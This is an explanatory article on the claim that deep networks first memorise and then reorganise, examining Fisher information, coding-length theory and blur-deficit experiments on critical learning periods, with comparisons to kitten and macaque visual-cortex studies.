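# Information plasticity and the claim that deep networks first memorise and then reorganise

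## What the account claims and where it came from

Information plasticity is a neural network's ability to redistribute information among its layers when its training data change. Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto, of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Matteo Rovere, of the Ann Romney Center for Neurologic Diseases in Boston, introduced the term in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, a 2017 preprint presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2019. In their account, a deep network quickly takes in information about its training data at first, then loses some of it while its accuracy keeps improving. In the process, the network loses information plasticity, so poor data early in training can cause damage that good data later fail to repair.

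The account borrows its central analogy from the neuroscience of vision, but its subject is the ordinary training of artificial networks.

### How a network trains

A network that recognises images turns one list of numbers into another. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, so the network has to map 30,000 numbers to a label such as "cat" or "dog". It does this in a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies numbers from the previous layer by adjustable parameters called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, units in the early layers depend on small patches of the picture and units in the later layers on large ones. Fine texture and overall shape therefore tend to be represented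 in different layers, which is why it matters how a network divides information among them.

With ten possible labels, the last layer produces ten scores, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Training then needs a single number, the loss, to measure how bad the predictions are. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, averaged over the examples. The loss on an example is close to zero when the network is nearly certain of the right answer. It is log 10, or about 2.3, when all ten labels get equal probability, and higher when the network is confident in a wrong answer.

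Stochastic gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the program takes a random batch of examples, computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *L* is the loss on the batch and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) defines an epoch as one complete pass through the training set. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so an epoch in batches of 128 takes 391 steps.

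Most practitioners lower the learning rate during training, on a schedule set in advance. In the main experiments of an earlier version of *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2018) start the rate at 0.05 and multiply it by 0.97 every epoch. This halves the rate about every 23 epochs and leaves less than a twentieth of it by epoch 100. As a result, the same gradient moves the weights far less late in training than early on, whatever else has changed in the network, and much of the dispute over information plasticity is about this effect.

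Weight decay and batch normalisation also matter for the measurements. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight that does nothing to reduce the loss tends to shrink away. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network so that, across each batch, every unit's input has a standard mean and spread, which the network can then adjust with two learned numbers. As a result, doubling all the weights that feed a normalised unit leaves the network's output essentially unchanged. A fixed-size change to one of those weights then has less effect than before, so any measure based on such changes will also change.

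Accuracy is the share of examples that the network labels correctly. Training accuracy is measured on the images used to set the weights, and test accuracy on images kept aside. Hanada explains that the images are split this way because a network could memorise every training example and label them all correctly, with no guarantee that it would work on anything new. A network that does well on the test images is said to generalise.

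### Kittens, monkeys and synapses

In the early 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel stitched shut one eye of newborn kittens. They had in mind children born with cataracts, who often see poorly even after surgeons remove the clouded lens. Like a cataract, a closed lid lets light through but blocks the shapes of objects. Wiesel recounted in his Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (1981), that kittens with one eye closed for their first three months were blind in that eye after it opened, and that most cells in their primary visual cortex responded only to the other eye. Closing an eye in adult cats caused no such change. Hubel and Wiesel called the early window of vulnerability the critical period.

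The damage was in the cortex. Wiesel reported that in macaques that had undergone the same procedure, the retina and the responses of the relay station between eye and cortex looked normal, but nerve fibres serving the open eye had taken over much of the cortex that would have served the closed eye. The effect depended heavily on age. Before six weeks, a few days of closure were enough to shift the balance between the eyes. In the second year it took months, and by one and a half to two years the monkeys had lost this kind of plasticity.

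Disuse alone does not explain the effect. In *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited*, Mitchell and Maurer (2022) recall that closing both eyes changed the responses of cortical cells much less than closing one eye for an equivalent time. This led Hubel and Wiesel to suggest that the two eyes compete for connections. The review also shows that some of the classic evidence is thin. Hubel and Wiesel based their date for the end of the cat's critical period, around three months, on a single animal. Later work, based on only a handful of cats, put the end between eight months and a year. The blindness was not always permanent either, since some kittens deprived from near birth until four months of age later recovered substantial acuity. Neuroscientists therefore distinguish a critical period, whose effects are irreversible, from a sensitive period of heightened but reversible plasticity. The distinction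 also matters for networks.

In a later cat study, from 1980, Carl Olson and Ralph Freeman closed one eye of kittens for just 10 to 12 days, starting at different ages, to trace how vulnerability rises and falls in early life. Their curve, too, came from only 14 deprived animals. Achille and colleagues adapted this design for networks, replacing the closed eye with blurred images and days with epochs.

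A second area of biology concerns the number of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Pasko Rakic and colleagues counted them in macaque cortex in the 1980s. According to the review *Pyramidal cell development*, their data show that synaptic connectivity peaks at about three and a half months of age and then declines. Biologists call this loss pruning. Achille and colleagues compare a curve of synaptic density in macaque visual cortex with their own curve for networks and point out that both rise steeply and then decline.

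That shape is less universal than the comparison might suggest. Counts from human brains led other researchers to conclude that different cortical areas mature at different rates, and *Pyramidal cell development* cautions that neither the human nor the macaque data accounted for cell death or the growth of the cortex. In mice, *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* found a steady net increase in synapses over the first months of life, with no early peak. Neuroscientists also disagree about the word "reorganisation". *Against cortical reorganisation* traces many current assumptions about it to the kitten experiments and points out that a cell's preference for one eye is a matter of degree.

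None of this settles anything about artificial networks, and Achille and colleagues do not base their argument on it. They use well-known biological phenomena to study systems that nobody understands well, a method they call "Artificial Neuroscience", and they say they are not trying to show that networks are valid models of the brain.

### Nothing is cut

The biological vocabulary can mislead because pruning removes synapses in a cortex but removed no connections in the networks that Achille and colleagues trained. They describe the connectivity as "formally fixed at all times during training".

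A network's output can come to depend more or less on each connection. Achille and colleagues call this dependence the effective connectivity and estimate it with Fisher information, which measures how much the network's output probabilities shift when its weights move slightly. A connection counts as weak if its weight can move without disturbing the output. They also use Fisher information to gauge how much the weights record about the training data, reasoning that a weight that must be stored precisely carries more information than one that tolerates error. "Pruning" here means a fall in measured dependence. Engineers also use the word for deliberately deleting weights, which is a separate operation. An experimenter would have to delete weights to check whether a fall in Fisher information means that more of them could safely be removed.

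### From the 2017 preprint to the 2019 paper

The paper's emphasis changed between versions. The abstract of the May 2018 manuscript is mainly about critical periods. It describes Fisher information as a measure of connection strength and suggests that strong connections form in the first few epochs and then "do not appear to change during additional training". The ICLR abstract keeps that suggestion and adds two stronger ones. The first is that information in the weights rises and then decreases, with the decrease "preventing redistribution of information resources". The abstract calls this a loss of information plasticity, a term the manuscript had used in its text. The second is that forgetting, meaning this decrease in information, is critical to learning good representations, which ignore irrelevant variation (invariance) and keep separate factors apart (disentanglement). Achille and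 colleagues base the second suggestion on theoretical results in the literature as well as their own experiments.

In the 2018 text, training has a "learning phase" followed by "consolidation" or "compression". The names now in use are the memorisation phase, when Fisher information rises, and the reorganisation phase, when it falls. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby had proposed a different two-phase account in 2017, which concerned the activations (the signals that pass through a network as it processes an input) rather than the weights.

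### Five claims

The account contains at least five claims, which are easier to test separately because some could be true while others are false. For instance, Fisher information might rise and fall for reasons unrelated to memorising, and early damage might be real but unrelated to Fisher information.

1. *Information in the weights rises fast and then falls while accuracy improves.* This is a claim about a measurement. It gains support if the same curve appears in different kinds of network, on different data and with different ways of estimating the information. It loses support if the peak goes away under another learning-rate schedule, or once the measurement allows for changes in the overall size of the weights. The timing relative to accuracy also needs care. In the 2018 manuscript the fall begins as performance starts to level off and leaves it unchanged, which is a weaker statement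 than a fall during continued improvement.

2. *The rise is memorisation, and the fall is the removal of redundant connections.* No curve of Fisher information can establish this alone, because it is a claim about what the curve means. One would want to see the network storing details peculiar to its training images during the rise, and to find that more of its weights can be deleted without harm as the fall proceeds. If test accuracy climbs in step with training accuracy during the rise, the network is learning patterns that carry over to new images, and "memorisation" in the everyday sense is the wrong word. The fall could still be a removal of redundancy in that case, so the two halves need separate evidence. A further possibility is that Fisher information falls simply because the predictions have become confident, since small changes in the weights then barely alter the output probabilities.

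3. *Temporary deficits do most harm during the rise.* A deficit is a corruption of the training data, such as blur, that the experimenter later removes. The natural test places a deficit of constant length at different points in training, always follows it with plenty of clean data, and compares the final test accuracies. Harm that peaks along with Fisher information and then fades would fit the claim. The obvious rival is the learning rate: a network that first meets clean images at epoch 100 has to learn from them in much smaller steps. Experimenters can hold the rate constant throughout, or put it back to its starting value when the deficit ends, as Pawlak (2025) did in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*. If the harm vanishes under such a reset, the schedule explains it at least as well as the phase of training does. A stricter test would shift the Fisher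 peak to a different epoch and see whether the vulnerable window moves with it.

4. *After the fall, the network can no longer redistribute information among its layers.* The evidence has to come from individual layers, since the total could stay constant while the shares change. The claim predicts that the shares adjust when a deficit ends early and stay put when it ends late. But "does not" is weaker than "cannot". If raising the learning rate is enough to get the layers moving again, the network had the ability all along and the training procedure failed to use it; in the biologists' terms, the period was sensitive and not critical. Final accuracy is an indirect guide here. A network might regain full accuracy with its layers still divided in the old way, and that would show that the division mattered less than Achille and colleagues suppose.

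5. *The fall helps the network generalise.* It is not enough that Fisher information falls while test accuracy rises, because many things change together over a training run. The telling experiment would prevent the fall, or bring it about sooner, with as little other disturbance as possible, and look at test accuracy. Networks that generalise well without any fall would count against the claim. Achille and colleagues themselves supplied a reason for caution in 2018. Fisher information approximates the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply the loss rises around the current weights, and many researchers had linked low final curvature to good generalisation. The manuscript suggests that final curvature may be "an epiphenomenon rather than the cause", with performance settled earlier, while the network crosses a region of high curvature.

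## Information in the weights and how Fisher information measures it

If a weight can change without affecting a network's output, its exact value holds no information that the network uses. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) use this idea to define the information in a weight by how the loss changes when they perturb it. Soatto and Achille's (2019) lecture slides, *The Emergence Theory of Representation Learning*, use a garbled sentence as an analogy: "Thif is a vevy moisy party". Readers can still understand it, so the exact letters carry less information than they might have.

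Measuring the information in a trained network's weights requires perturbing them, because the weights are fixed numbers. Claude Shannon's measures of information apply to random quantities, and they tend to be zero or infinite for fixed ones.

### The Fisher matrix

Perturbing the weights shifts the output probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of that shift. For two distributions *p* and *q* over labels, it is the average of log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) over labels *y* drawn from *p*. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

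For a small change δ in the weights *w*, the divergence averaged over inputs *x* is approximately quadratic:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(y|x)\,\|\,p_{w+\delta}(y|x)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta$$

Here *F* is the Fisher information matrix:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\big[\nabla_w \log p_w(y|x)\,\nabla_w \log p_w(y|x)^{\top}\big]$$

The Fisher information matrix has one row and one column for every weight. The diagonal entry for a weight is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of a label changes as that weight changes. The off-diagonal entries describe how changes in two weights combine. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives the expansion of the divergence with its factor of one half. Achille and colleagues omit this factor in their paper on critical periods, as do Achille,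 Paolini and Soatto. The mistake doubles every divergence calculated from the formula, so it doesn't change the shape of any curve.

For example, logistic regression with a single weight *w* and input *x* gives label 1 the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*wx*)) and label 0 the probability 1 − *p*. The log-probability changes with *w* at the rate (1 − *p*)*x* if the label is 1 and −*px* if it is 0. Averaging the squares of these rates gives *F* = *p*(1 − *p*)*x*². At *w* = 0 and *x* = 2, *p* is one half and *F* is 1. Moving *w* to 0.1 should then produce a divergence of ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005 nats, and the exact figure is 0.00499. At *w* = 3, *p* is 0.9975 and *F* is about 0.01.

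The labels in the definition come from the model's own probabilities, but many researchers use the training labels instead and call the result the "empirical Fisher". Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that this quantity is not an estimate of the Fisher matrix and in general does not capture curvature. In the one-weight model at *w* = 3, a training label of 1 gives 0.00002 and a training label of 0 gives almost 4, while the true value is 0.01. The name is ambiguous because statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the version with real inputs and labels drawn from the model. Achille and colleagues draw labels from the model. They also report that ordinary gradients, which use the correct labels, show no clear trend in size or spread over training.

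Two tasks with the same images therefore have the same Fisher matrix at the same weights. The correct labels affect the matrix only by changing the weights that training reaches.

A network with a million weights has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries, so researchers usually report only its trace, the sum of the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{tr}\,F = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\big[\|\nabla_w \log p_w(y|x)\|^2\big]$$

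Adding independent noise of variance σ² to every weight gives an expected divergence of ½σ² tr *F*. The trace therefore measures the network's sensitivity to equal noise in all its weights, and summing the diagonal entries of *F* for one layer's weights gives that layer's share.

The trace does not capture how weights work together. If the output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing, yet both diagonal entries can be large. The determinant reflects this dependence, and Achille and colleagues found the same qualitative trend when they approximated its logarithm. However, the trace and determinant can move in opposite directions. If the sensitivities along a matrix's two main directions change from 100 and 0.01 to 10 and 1, the trace falls from about 100 to 11 while the determinant rises from 1 to 10. The theory below is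 mostly about the determinant, but the published curves mostly show the trace.

### Two ways to estimate it

The Monte Carlo method follows the definition by picking an image, running the network, drawing a label from the output probabilities and squaring the length of the gradient of that label's log-probability. It then averages the result over many draws. Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, analyse two common random estimators of the diagonal and conclude that their variance is too important to neglect. The variance is large in the one-weight model at *w* = 3, where 99.75% of draws contribute 0.00002 each and the rest contribute almost 4 each. A sample of 100 draws misses the rare label 78% of the time, and the estimate is then about 400 times too small. Confident networks therefore need many draws or an exact sum over the labels, which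 for ten classes takes ten gradients per image.

A different weakness led Achille and colleagues to use this method mainly on ResNets, networks with shortcut connections that carry signals past some of the layers. The estimate depends on gradients at a single point, so it is noisy where the loss surface is rough. ResNets have a comparatively smooth surface. For other architectures the authors fitted noise to the weights instead. These include All-CNN, the plain convolutional network in which they compared layers. They look for the diagonal covariance matrix Σ that minimises

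$$\mathbb{E}_{w'\sim N(w,\Sigma)}\big[L(w')\big] - \beta \log|\Sigma|$$

The first term penalises noise that raises the loss *L*, and the second rewards all noise. The program therefore adds a lot of noise to weights where it barely raises the loss, and little to the others. On a quadratic surface, the noise variance for each weight is proportional to β/*H*ᵢᵢ, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so the curvature can be read from the noise levels. A larger β spreads the noise over a wider neighbourhood and averages out more of the surface's roughness.

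The two methods measure slightly different things because noise fitting uses the loss, and therefore the correct labels, so it estimates the Hessian rather than the Fisher matrix. Kunstner and colleagues bound the gap between the two matrices by the size of the prediction errors, and the gap closes when the model fits the data perfectly. In a plain network of rectified linear units, which pass positive signals and block negative ones, the diagonals of the two matrices agree almost everywhere even when predictions are poor, because the output is piecewise linear in each single weight. All-CNN uses batch normalisation, which breaks that property. Its layer-by-layer figures may therefore differ from the true Fisher information early in training, when errors are large.

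### Information as a coding length

Achille, Paolini and Soatto place Fisher information inside a broader definition. Imagine sending a trained network to someone over an expensive line. Before seeing any data, sender and receiver agree on a distribution *P* over possible weights. After training on the dataset 𝒟, the sender chooses a distribution *Q*, a cloud around the trained weights, and transmits the weights only as precisely as the cloud requires. The cost is KL(*Q* ‖ *P*). A wide cloud is cheap to send but makes for worse predictions. The best compromise minimises

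$$C_\beta(\mathcal{D};P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[L_{\mathcal{D}}(w)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

where β is the price of one nat in units of training loss. The information in the weights at level β is the KL term at the best *Q*. The authors call *P* and *Q* the pre-distribution and post-distribution to keep them apart from a Bayesian prior and posterior. The trained weights have definite values, and *P* and *Q* are only a choice of code.

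The absolute length of a description of the weights means little. The labels of CIFAR-10 take up 50,000 × log 10 nats, or about 115,000, which is roughly 20 kilobytes. The description would have to be much shorter than that to show that the network had not simply stored the labels. The paper concedes that it is far longer for typical networks, and studies how the length changes with β.

Fisher information comes from a Gaussian code. Let *P* be centred on zero with variance λ² for every weight, and let *Q* be centred on weights *w*\* at a local minimum of the loss. The best covariance for *Q* is then

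$$\Sigma^* = \beta\Big(H + \frac{\beta}{\lambda^2} I\Big)^{-1}$$

The published formula has β/2 in both places, again because of the missing half. A direction with curvature *h* contributes about ½ log(1 + λ²*h*/β) nats, apart from a term for the size of the weights and a correction of at most half a nat. This contribution is zero for a perfectly flat direction. Once the curvature is large, every fourfold increase adds one bit, because it halves the tolerable error in the weight. Summed over all directions, the part that depends on curvature is essentially half the log-determinant of *H*, and *F* can replace *H* when the network predicts its training labels well. The total also contains a term in log λ that grows without limit as *P* gets wider, so only differences between log-determinants have a clear meaning.

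Shannon information comes from another choice of *P*. Suppose the datasets come from a known source. The *P* that minimises the average KL divergence KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) over those datasets is the overall distribution of trained weights. The minimum average is the mutual information *I*(*w*; 𝒟), which measures how much the weights reveal about which dataset produced them. For the same *Q*, any fixed Gaussian *P* gives an average at least as large. Computing the Shannon value would require knowing every possible dataset and the weights that training would produce from it, whereas the Fisher value can be computed from one network and one dataset.

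The weights of a freshly initialised network contain no Shannon information about the dataset, because they are random numbers drawn independently of it. Their Fisher information is still positive, because perturbing the weights changes the network's outputs.

Coding length bears on generalisation through the PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). For a loss between 0 and 1, *N* independent training examples, a *P* fixed in advance and any constant γ above one half, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ε for every *Q*:

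$$L_{\text{test}}(Q) \le \frac{1}{1-\frac{1}{2\gamma}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[L_{\mathcal{D}}(w)] + \frac{\gamma}{N}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big)\Big]$$

Apart from the last term, the bracket is *C* with β = γ/*N*. Weights that fit the training data and have a short description therefore have guaranteed performance on new data. A long description makes the guarantee useless but does not imply bad performance.

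In practice such bounds are often loose and depend heavily on the choice of *P*, as *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) notes. Some are still informative for large networks, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) cites examples for deep networks and language models. For a Fisher-based bound, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) constructs *Q* so that the KL term scales with the log-determinant of the Fisher matrix, which extends a result for linear models to non-linear architectures.

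### From low information to invariance

The argument about invariance begins with the activations. A nuisance is anything that affects the input but carries no information about the label, such as the lighting in a photograph of a cat. Achille and Soatto (2018), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, show that for a representation, ignoring nuisances is equivalent to containing as little information as the task allows. Let *z* be a representation of the image *x* that keeps everything *x* contains about the label *y*, and let *n* be a nuisance. Then

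$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y)$$

Whatever *z* contains about the label and the nuisance must come through the image. Since the label and nuisance are independent, *z* must hold at least *I*(*z*; *y*) + *I*(*z*; *n*) nats about the image. *I*(*z*; *y*) equals *I*(*x*; *y*) because *z* has lost nothing about the label. If there are ten equally likely labels and the image fully determines the label, this term is 2.3 nats. A representation with 10 nats about the image can therefore hold up to 7.7 nats about lighting and other nuisances, while one with exactly 2.3 nats can hold none.

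Real activations are far from this minimum, since a trained classifier's last layer often holds enough information to reconstruct the image. Achille, Paolini and Soatto therefore count only what they call effective information, which is the information about the image that would remain in the activations if as much noise were added to the weights as the code tolerates (covariance β*F*⁻¹). When the Fisher information is low, this hypothetical noise is large and masks fine differences between images.

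To first order, noise in the weights becomes noise in the activations with covariance β*JF*⁻¹*J*ᵀ, where *J* contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights. Two images remain distinguishable only if their activations differ by more than this noise. Dividing *F* by ten multiplies the noise variance by ten and divides the Fisher information of the activations about the image by ten. The printed formula contains *JFJ*ᵀ where the derivation gives the inverse of *JF*⁻¹*J*ᵀ. These matrices generally differ, but scaling *F* scales both by the same factor.

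The last part of the argument concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The loss it minimises has no term for Fisher information, but if SGD's randomness drives it away from sharply curved regions, ordinary training would still lower the Fisher information. That would reduce the effective information in the activations and, if it also reduced the Shannon information, tighten the guarantee on test performance. Later work has questioned the assumptions behind each of these steps.

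### How well the premises hold

The formula for the Gaussian code's covariance, Σ\*, relies on a quadratic approximation that is accurate only close to the trained weights. Taking β small is meant to keep the cloud narrow enough for the approximation to hold. But neural networks have a great many perfectly flat directions, and in these the formula gives a variance of λ² however small β is. The cloud is then as wide as *P* itself in those directions and extends far beyond the region where the approximation is guaranteed to hold.

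In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) replace the classical theory for cases where the Fisher matrix is singular, meaning that some directions in weight space have no effect to second order. In a regular model with *k* weights, the volume of weight space within an error *e* of the best solution shrinks like *e*^(*k*/2). In a singular model it shrinks like *e* to a smaller power, up to logarithmic factors. This power, called the learning coefficient, sets the leading term of the code length, rather than the curvature. They compared estimates of a local version of the coefficient with how far they could compress Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with larger coefficients were generally harder to compress, and when compression meant storing weights at lower precision, the relation was close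 to linear over much of training. This supports measuring information by tolerance to error but undercuts the log-determinant as the right formula for it.

The trace of the Fisher matrix also depends on how the weights are scaled. Take a two-layer network whose output is *w*₂*w*₁*x*. Setting both weights to 1 gives the same function as setting them to 10 and 0.1, but the trace is proportional to *w*₁² + *w*₂² and is about fifty times larger in the second case. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) instead uses tr(*F*⁻¹*H*), which does not change under smooth changes of coordinates that preserve the function. But when a network fits its data perfectly and *F* is invertible, *F* and *H* coincide and the measure equals the number of weights, whatever the network has learned. The version computed in the paper uses only the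 diagonals of the matrices and a damping constant, so it varies between networks but is only approximately invariant. Similarly, *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) finds that relative flatness, another attempted fix, respects these symmetries in its exact form but not in the approximation used in practice.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a local minimum, but the account of memorisation and reorganisation concerns training long before that point. Away from a minimum, the Hessian *H* can have directions of negative curvature, in which more noise lowers the loss and no finite amount of noise is optimal. Achille, Paolini and Soatto replace *H* with the Fisher information *F*, which has no such directions, and treat the result as valid everywhere.

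The replacement works, but it changes what is measured. In the middle of training, the Fisher version measures how precisely one must store the weights to preserve the network's current outputs, whether those outputs are right or wrong. That is a reasonable thing to measure, and it matches the idea of effective connectivity well. But it is less obviously the amount the network has learned from its data, as the case of the untrained network showed.

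**The bias of SGD towards flat regions.** Achille, Paolini and Soatto use a result from physics for how long a randomly jostled particle takes to escape from a valley. The escape time depends on the free energy, *L* + (*T*/2) log|*F*|, where the temperature *T* is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. At equal loss, a sharp valley has a higher free energy and the particle leaves it sooner. The formula assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, but SGD's noise varies by direction. They acknowledge this and rely on extensions to uneven noise and on earlier experiments.

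They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes. After 30 epochs, smaller batches had led to much lower Fisher traces, as predicted. But halving the batch size doubles the number of steps per epoch, so the small-batch networks had also taken more training steps. In a second experiment, networks trained on fewer of the ten classes ended with less Fisher information. They take this as a sign that Fisher information tracks the content of the task. It may, but a two-class problem is also easier, and the more confident predictions that result lower Fisher information by themselves.

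Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*. They study deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear units, trained with squared error on noisy labels. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well but differ greatly in curvature. Using an established approximation to SGD, they solve exactly for the setting SGD selects, which is the one whose gradients fluctuate least from batch to batch. This is also the flattest solution when the label noise is equally strong in every output dimension. As the noise becomes more uneven, SGD moves to sharper solutions, with no limit on how sharp they get. Switching to full-batch gradient descent stopped the drift towards sharpness. The team also saw the same dependence on label noise in non-linear networks, including transformers, and with cross-entropy loss.

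Ahmed and colleagues reach the more traditional conclusion by assuming that gradient noise is proportional to the Fisher matrix. In their tests on small networks, the two had closely similar structure, but the predicted constant of proportionality was wrong. Their theorem also assumes zero training loss, which their large-batch runs on CIFAR-10 did not reach. The disagreement may be partly due to the data. Based on the analysis by Kunstner and colleagues, gradient noise should match the Fisher matrix only to the extent that the model's probabilities match the real spread of the labels. A preference for flat regions therefore seems to hold for some data and not others, so a general argument about deep networks cannot assume it.

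**From Fisher to Shannon.** The guarantee on test performance requires a small coding length, but the Gaussian code is much longer than necessary. Achille, Paolini and Soatto compared its length with the Shannon information in a toy problem where they could compute both. A model with one parameter had to estimate the mean of 100 random numbers, and they set it up so that many parameter values gave the same answer with different sharpness. The Gaussian code took between 4,000 and 5,000 nats, compared with about 4 for Shannon information, and they call the bound "remarkably loose".

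With 100 examples and a loss capped at 1, 4,000 nats would add at least 80 to the PAC-Bayes bound, making the bound useless, while 4 nats would add only 0.08. In the toy problem, smaller batches lowered both measures, and the authors argue that SGD can reduce the small quantity by reducing the large one. That is possible, but a drop from 5,000 to 4,000 in an upper bound does not by itself constrain a quantity near 4.

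To connect Shannon and Fisher information more tightly, they derive an approximation in which Shannon information depends on both curvature and stability, which is how far the final weights move when the training data change slightly. They illustrate it with a network trained to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart. When they replaced one training image, the final weights were close to the original ones, relative to the local curvature. Low Fisher information therefore keeps Shannon information low only if training is also stable, and a plot of Fisher information over training doesn't show stability. The approximation also assumes that the weights almost determine the dataset that produced them, which is hard to reconcile with weights that contain little information about it.

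**From flat weights to invariant activations.** The estimate of the mutual information between images and activations has the same difficulty. It assumes that an activation nearly determines the image that produced it, whereas an invariant representation maps many images to similar activations. A simpler result avoids this assumption by showing that the Fisher information of the noisy activations shrinks with that of the weights. But nobody adds this noise when the network runs, and another classifier trained on the clean activations could still detect the lighting. The result therefore concerns only what the original network can use reliably under perturbation, which is a weaker claim than invariance in the everyday sense.

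*Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) offers some empirical support for this link. It compares constrained and unconstrained networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. The constrained network's largest Hessian eigenvalue was smaller, meaning that its loss curved less in the sharpest direction, and its accuracy suffered less when the experimenters blurred the particles' momenta. The constraint could have produced both effects independently, though, so the comparison does not show that flatness caused the robustness.

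## Critical learning periods: experiments with temporary deficits

Achille and colleagues call a stretch of training a critical learning period if a temporary deficit during it lowers the network's final accuracy. They found such periods for some image deficits but not for others.

### Blurred images first, clean images later

Their main experiment trained a version of All-CNN with nine convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. For the first *t*₀ epochs, they blurred every image by shrinking it from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels and then enlarging it to its original size by interpolation, which removed fine detail. Training then continued on the original images for another 160 epochs. A control network trained only on the original images for 160 epochs, so every network trained on the same number of clean images.

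When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the networks ended up much less accurate than the control. In the worst cases they made three times as many errors.

Achille and colleagues write that no amount of additional training can overcome this damage. The main experiment cannot show this, because the learning rate falls by 3% every epoch. Every network gets 160 clean epochs, but the later the blur ends, the lower the learning rate is during them. The sum of the learning rates over those epochs roughly indicates how far the weights can still move. This sum is 30% of the control's if the blur ends at epoch 40, 16% if it ends at epoch 60, and less than 5% if it ends at epoch 100. Training for longer would barely change this, since the 160 clean epochs already supply more than 99% of what an endless run on the same schedule would add.

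The damage grows smoothly with the time spent training on blurred images. Achille and colleagues take this as evidence against the simple explanation that blurred training leads the network into a bad valley of the loss surface. If that were the cause, the network would either stay in the valley or escape completely, and the damage should jump at some length of blurred training. But a network has many filters, and the damage would also grow smoothly if some escaped while others stayed stuck.

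### Moving a deficit of fixed length

In the first experiment, longer deficits also ended later, so the effects of length and timing could not be separated. A second experiment therefore kept the blur at 40 epochs and varied when it began. The sensitivity at epoch *t* is the increase in final test error caused by a deficit that begins at that epoch. It was highest around epoch 30, in the middle of the period when accuracy normally climbs fastest. Deficits that began much later did little or no harm. Achille and colleagues also report that sensitivity closely follows the rise and fall of Fisher information in a network trained without a deficit.

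The peak marks when the deficit started, so the most harmful blur covered epochs 30 to 70. The experiment cannot show which of those epochs mattered most.

A falling learning rate could produce a similar hump by itself. Blur at the very start moves the weights a long way, but the rate is still high enough afterwards to move them back. Blur that starts at epoch 100 does little damage because the steps are already small. The worst time would be in between, when the steps are still large enough to do damage but will soon be too small to repair it. The other controls are needed to distinguish this explanation from a real change in the network.

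### What the controls rule out

The most informative control trained networks on upside-down images instead of blurred ones. These networks recovered quickly once the images were the right way up, however late that happened. They had the same shrinking learning rate as the networks trained on blurred images, so small steps late in training are not enough to cause lasting harm. The harm must also depend on what the network has to relearn. An upside-down photograph still has edges and textures, and filters that detect them remain useful when the picture is turned back.

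Achille and colleagues also permuted the labels, so that every image of one class had the label of another. The networks recovered from this as well. This change is even easier to undo, because the network can keep all its features and only has to reconnect them to the right outputs in its last layer.

Replacing the images with random noise caused lasting harm, but less than blurring them did. Each noise pattern had a label, which the network had to memorise. (Blank images would not have worked as a deficit, because the network quickly settles on a trivial solution and then cannot train on new data.) Noise contains no information about photographs, so if the damage came from missing useful data, noise should have been worse than blur. The paper's explanation is that blurred images contain enough information for the network to learn something false from them, namely that pictures have no fine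 structure.

The remaining controls varied the network and the training method:

| What changed | Result with a blur deficit | What it rules out as a necessary cause |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | A sharper critical period | Weak gradients in the early layers |
| Fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits) | A critical period | Convolution and natural images |
| Adam, which rescales each weight's steps using its past gradients | Similar to ordinary SGD | Plain SGD |
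| Constant learning rate | Similar, but over a longer time | A falling learning rate |
| No weight decay | A shorter, sharper critical period | Weight decay |

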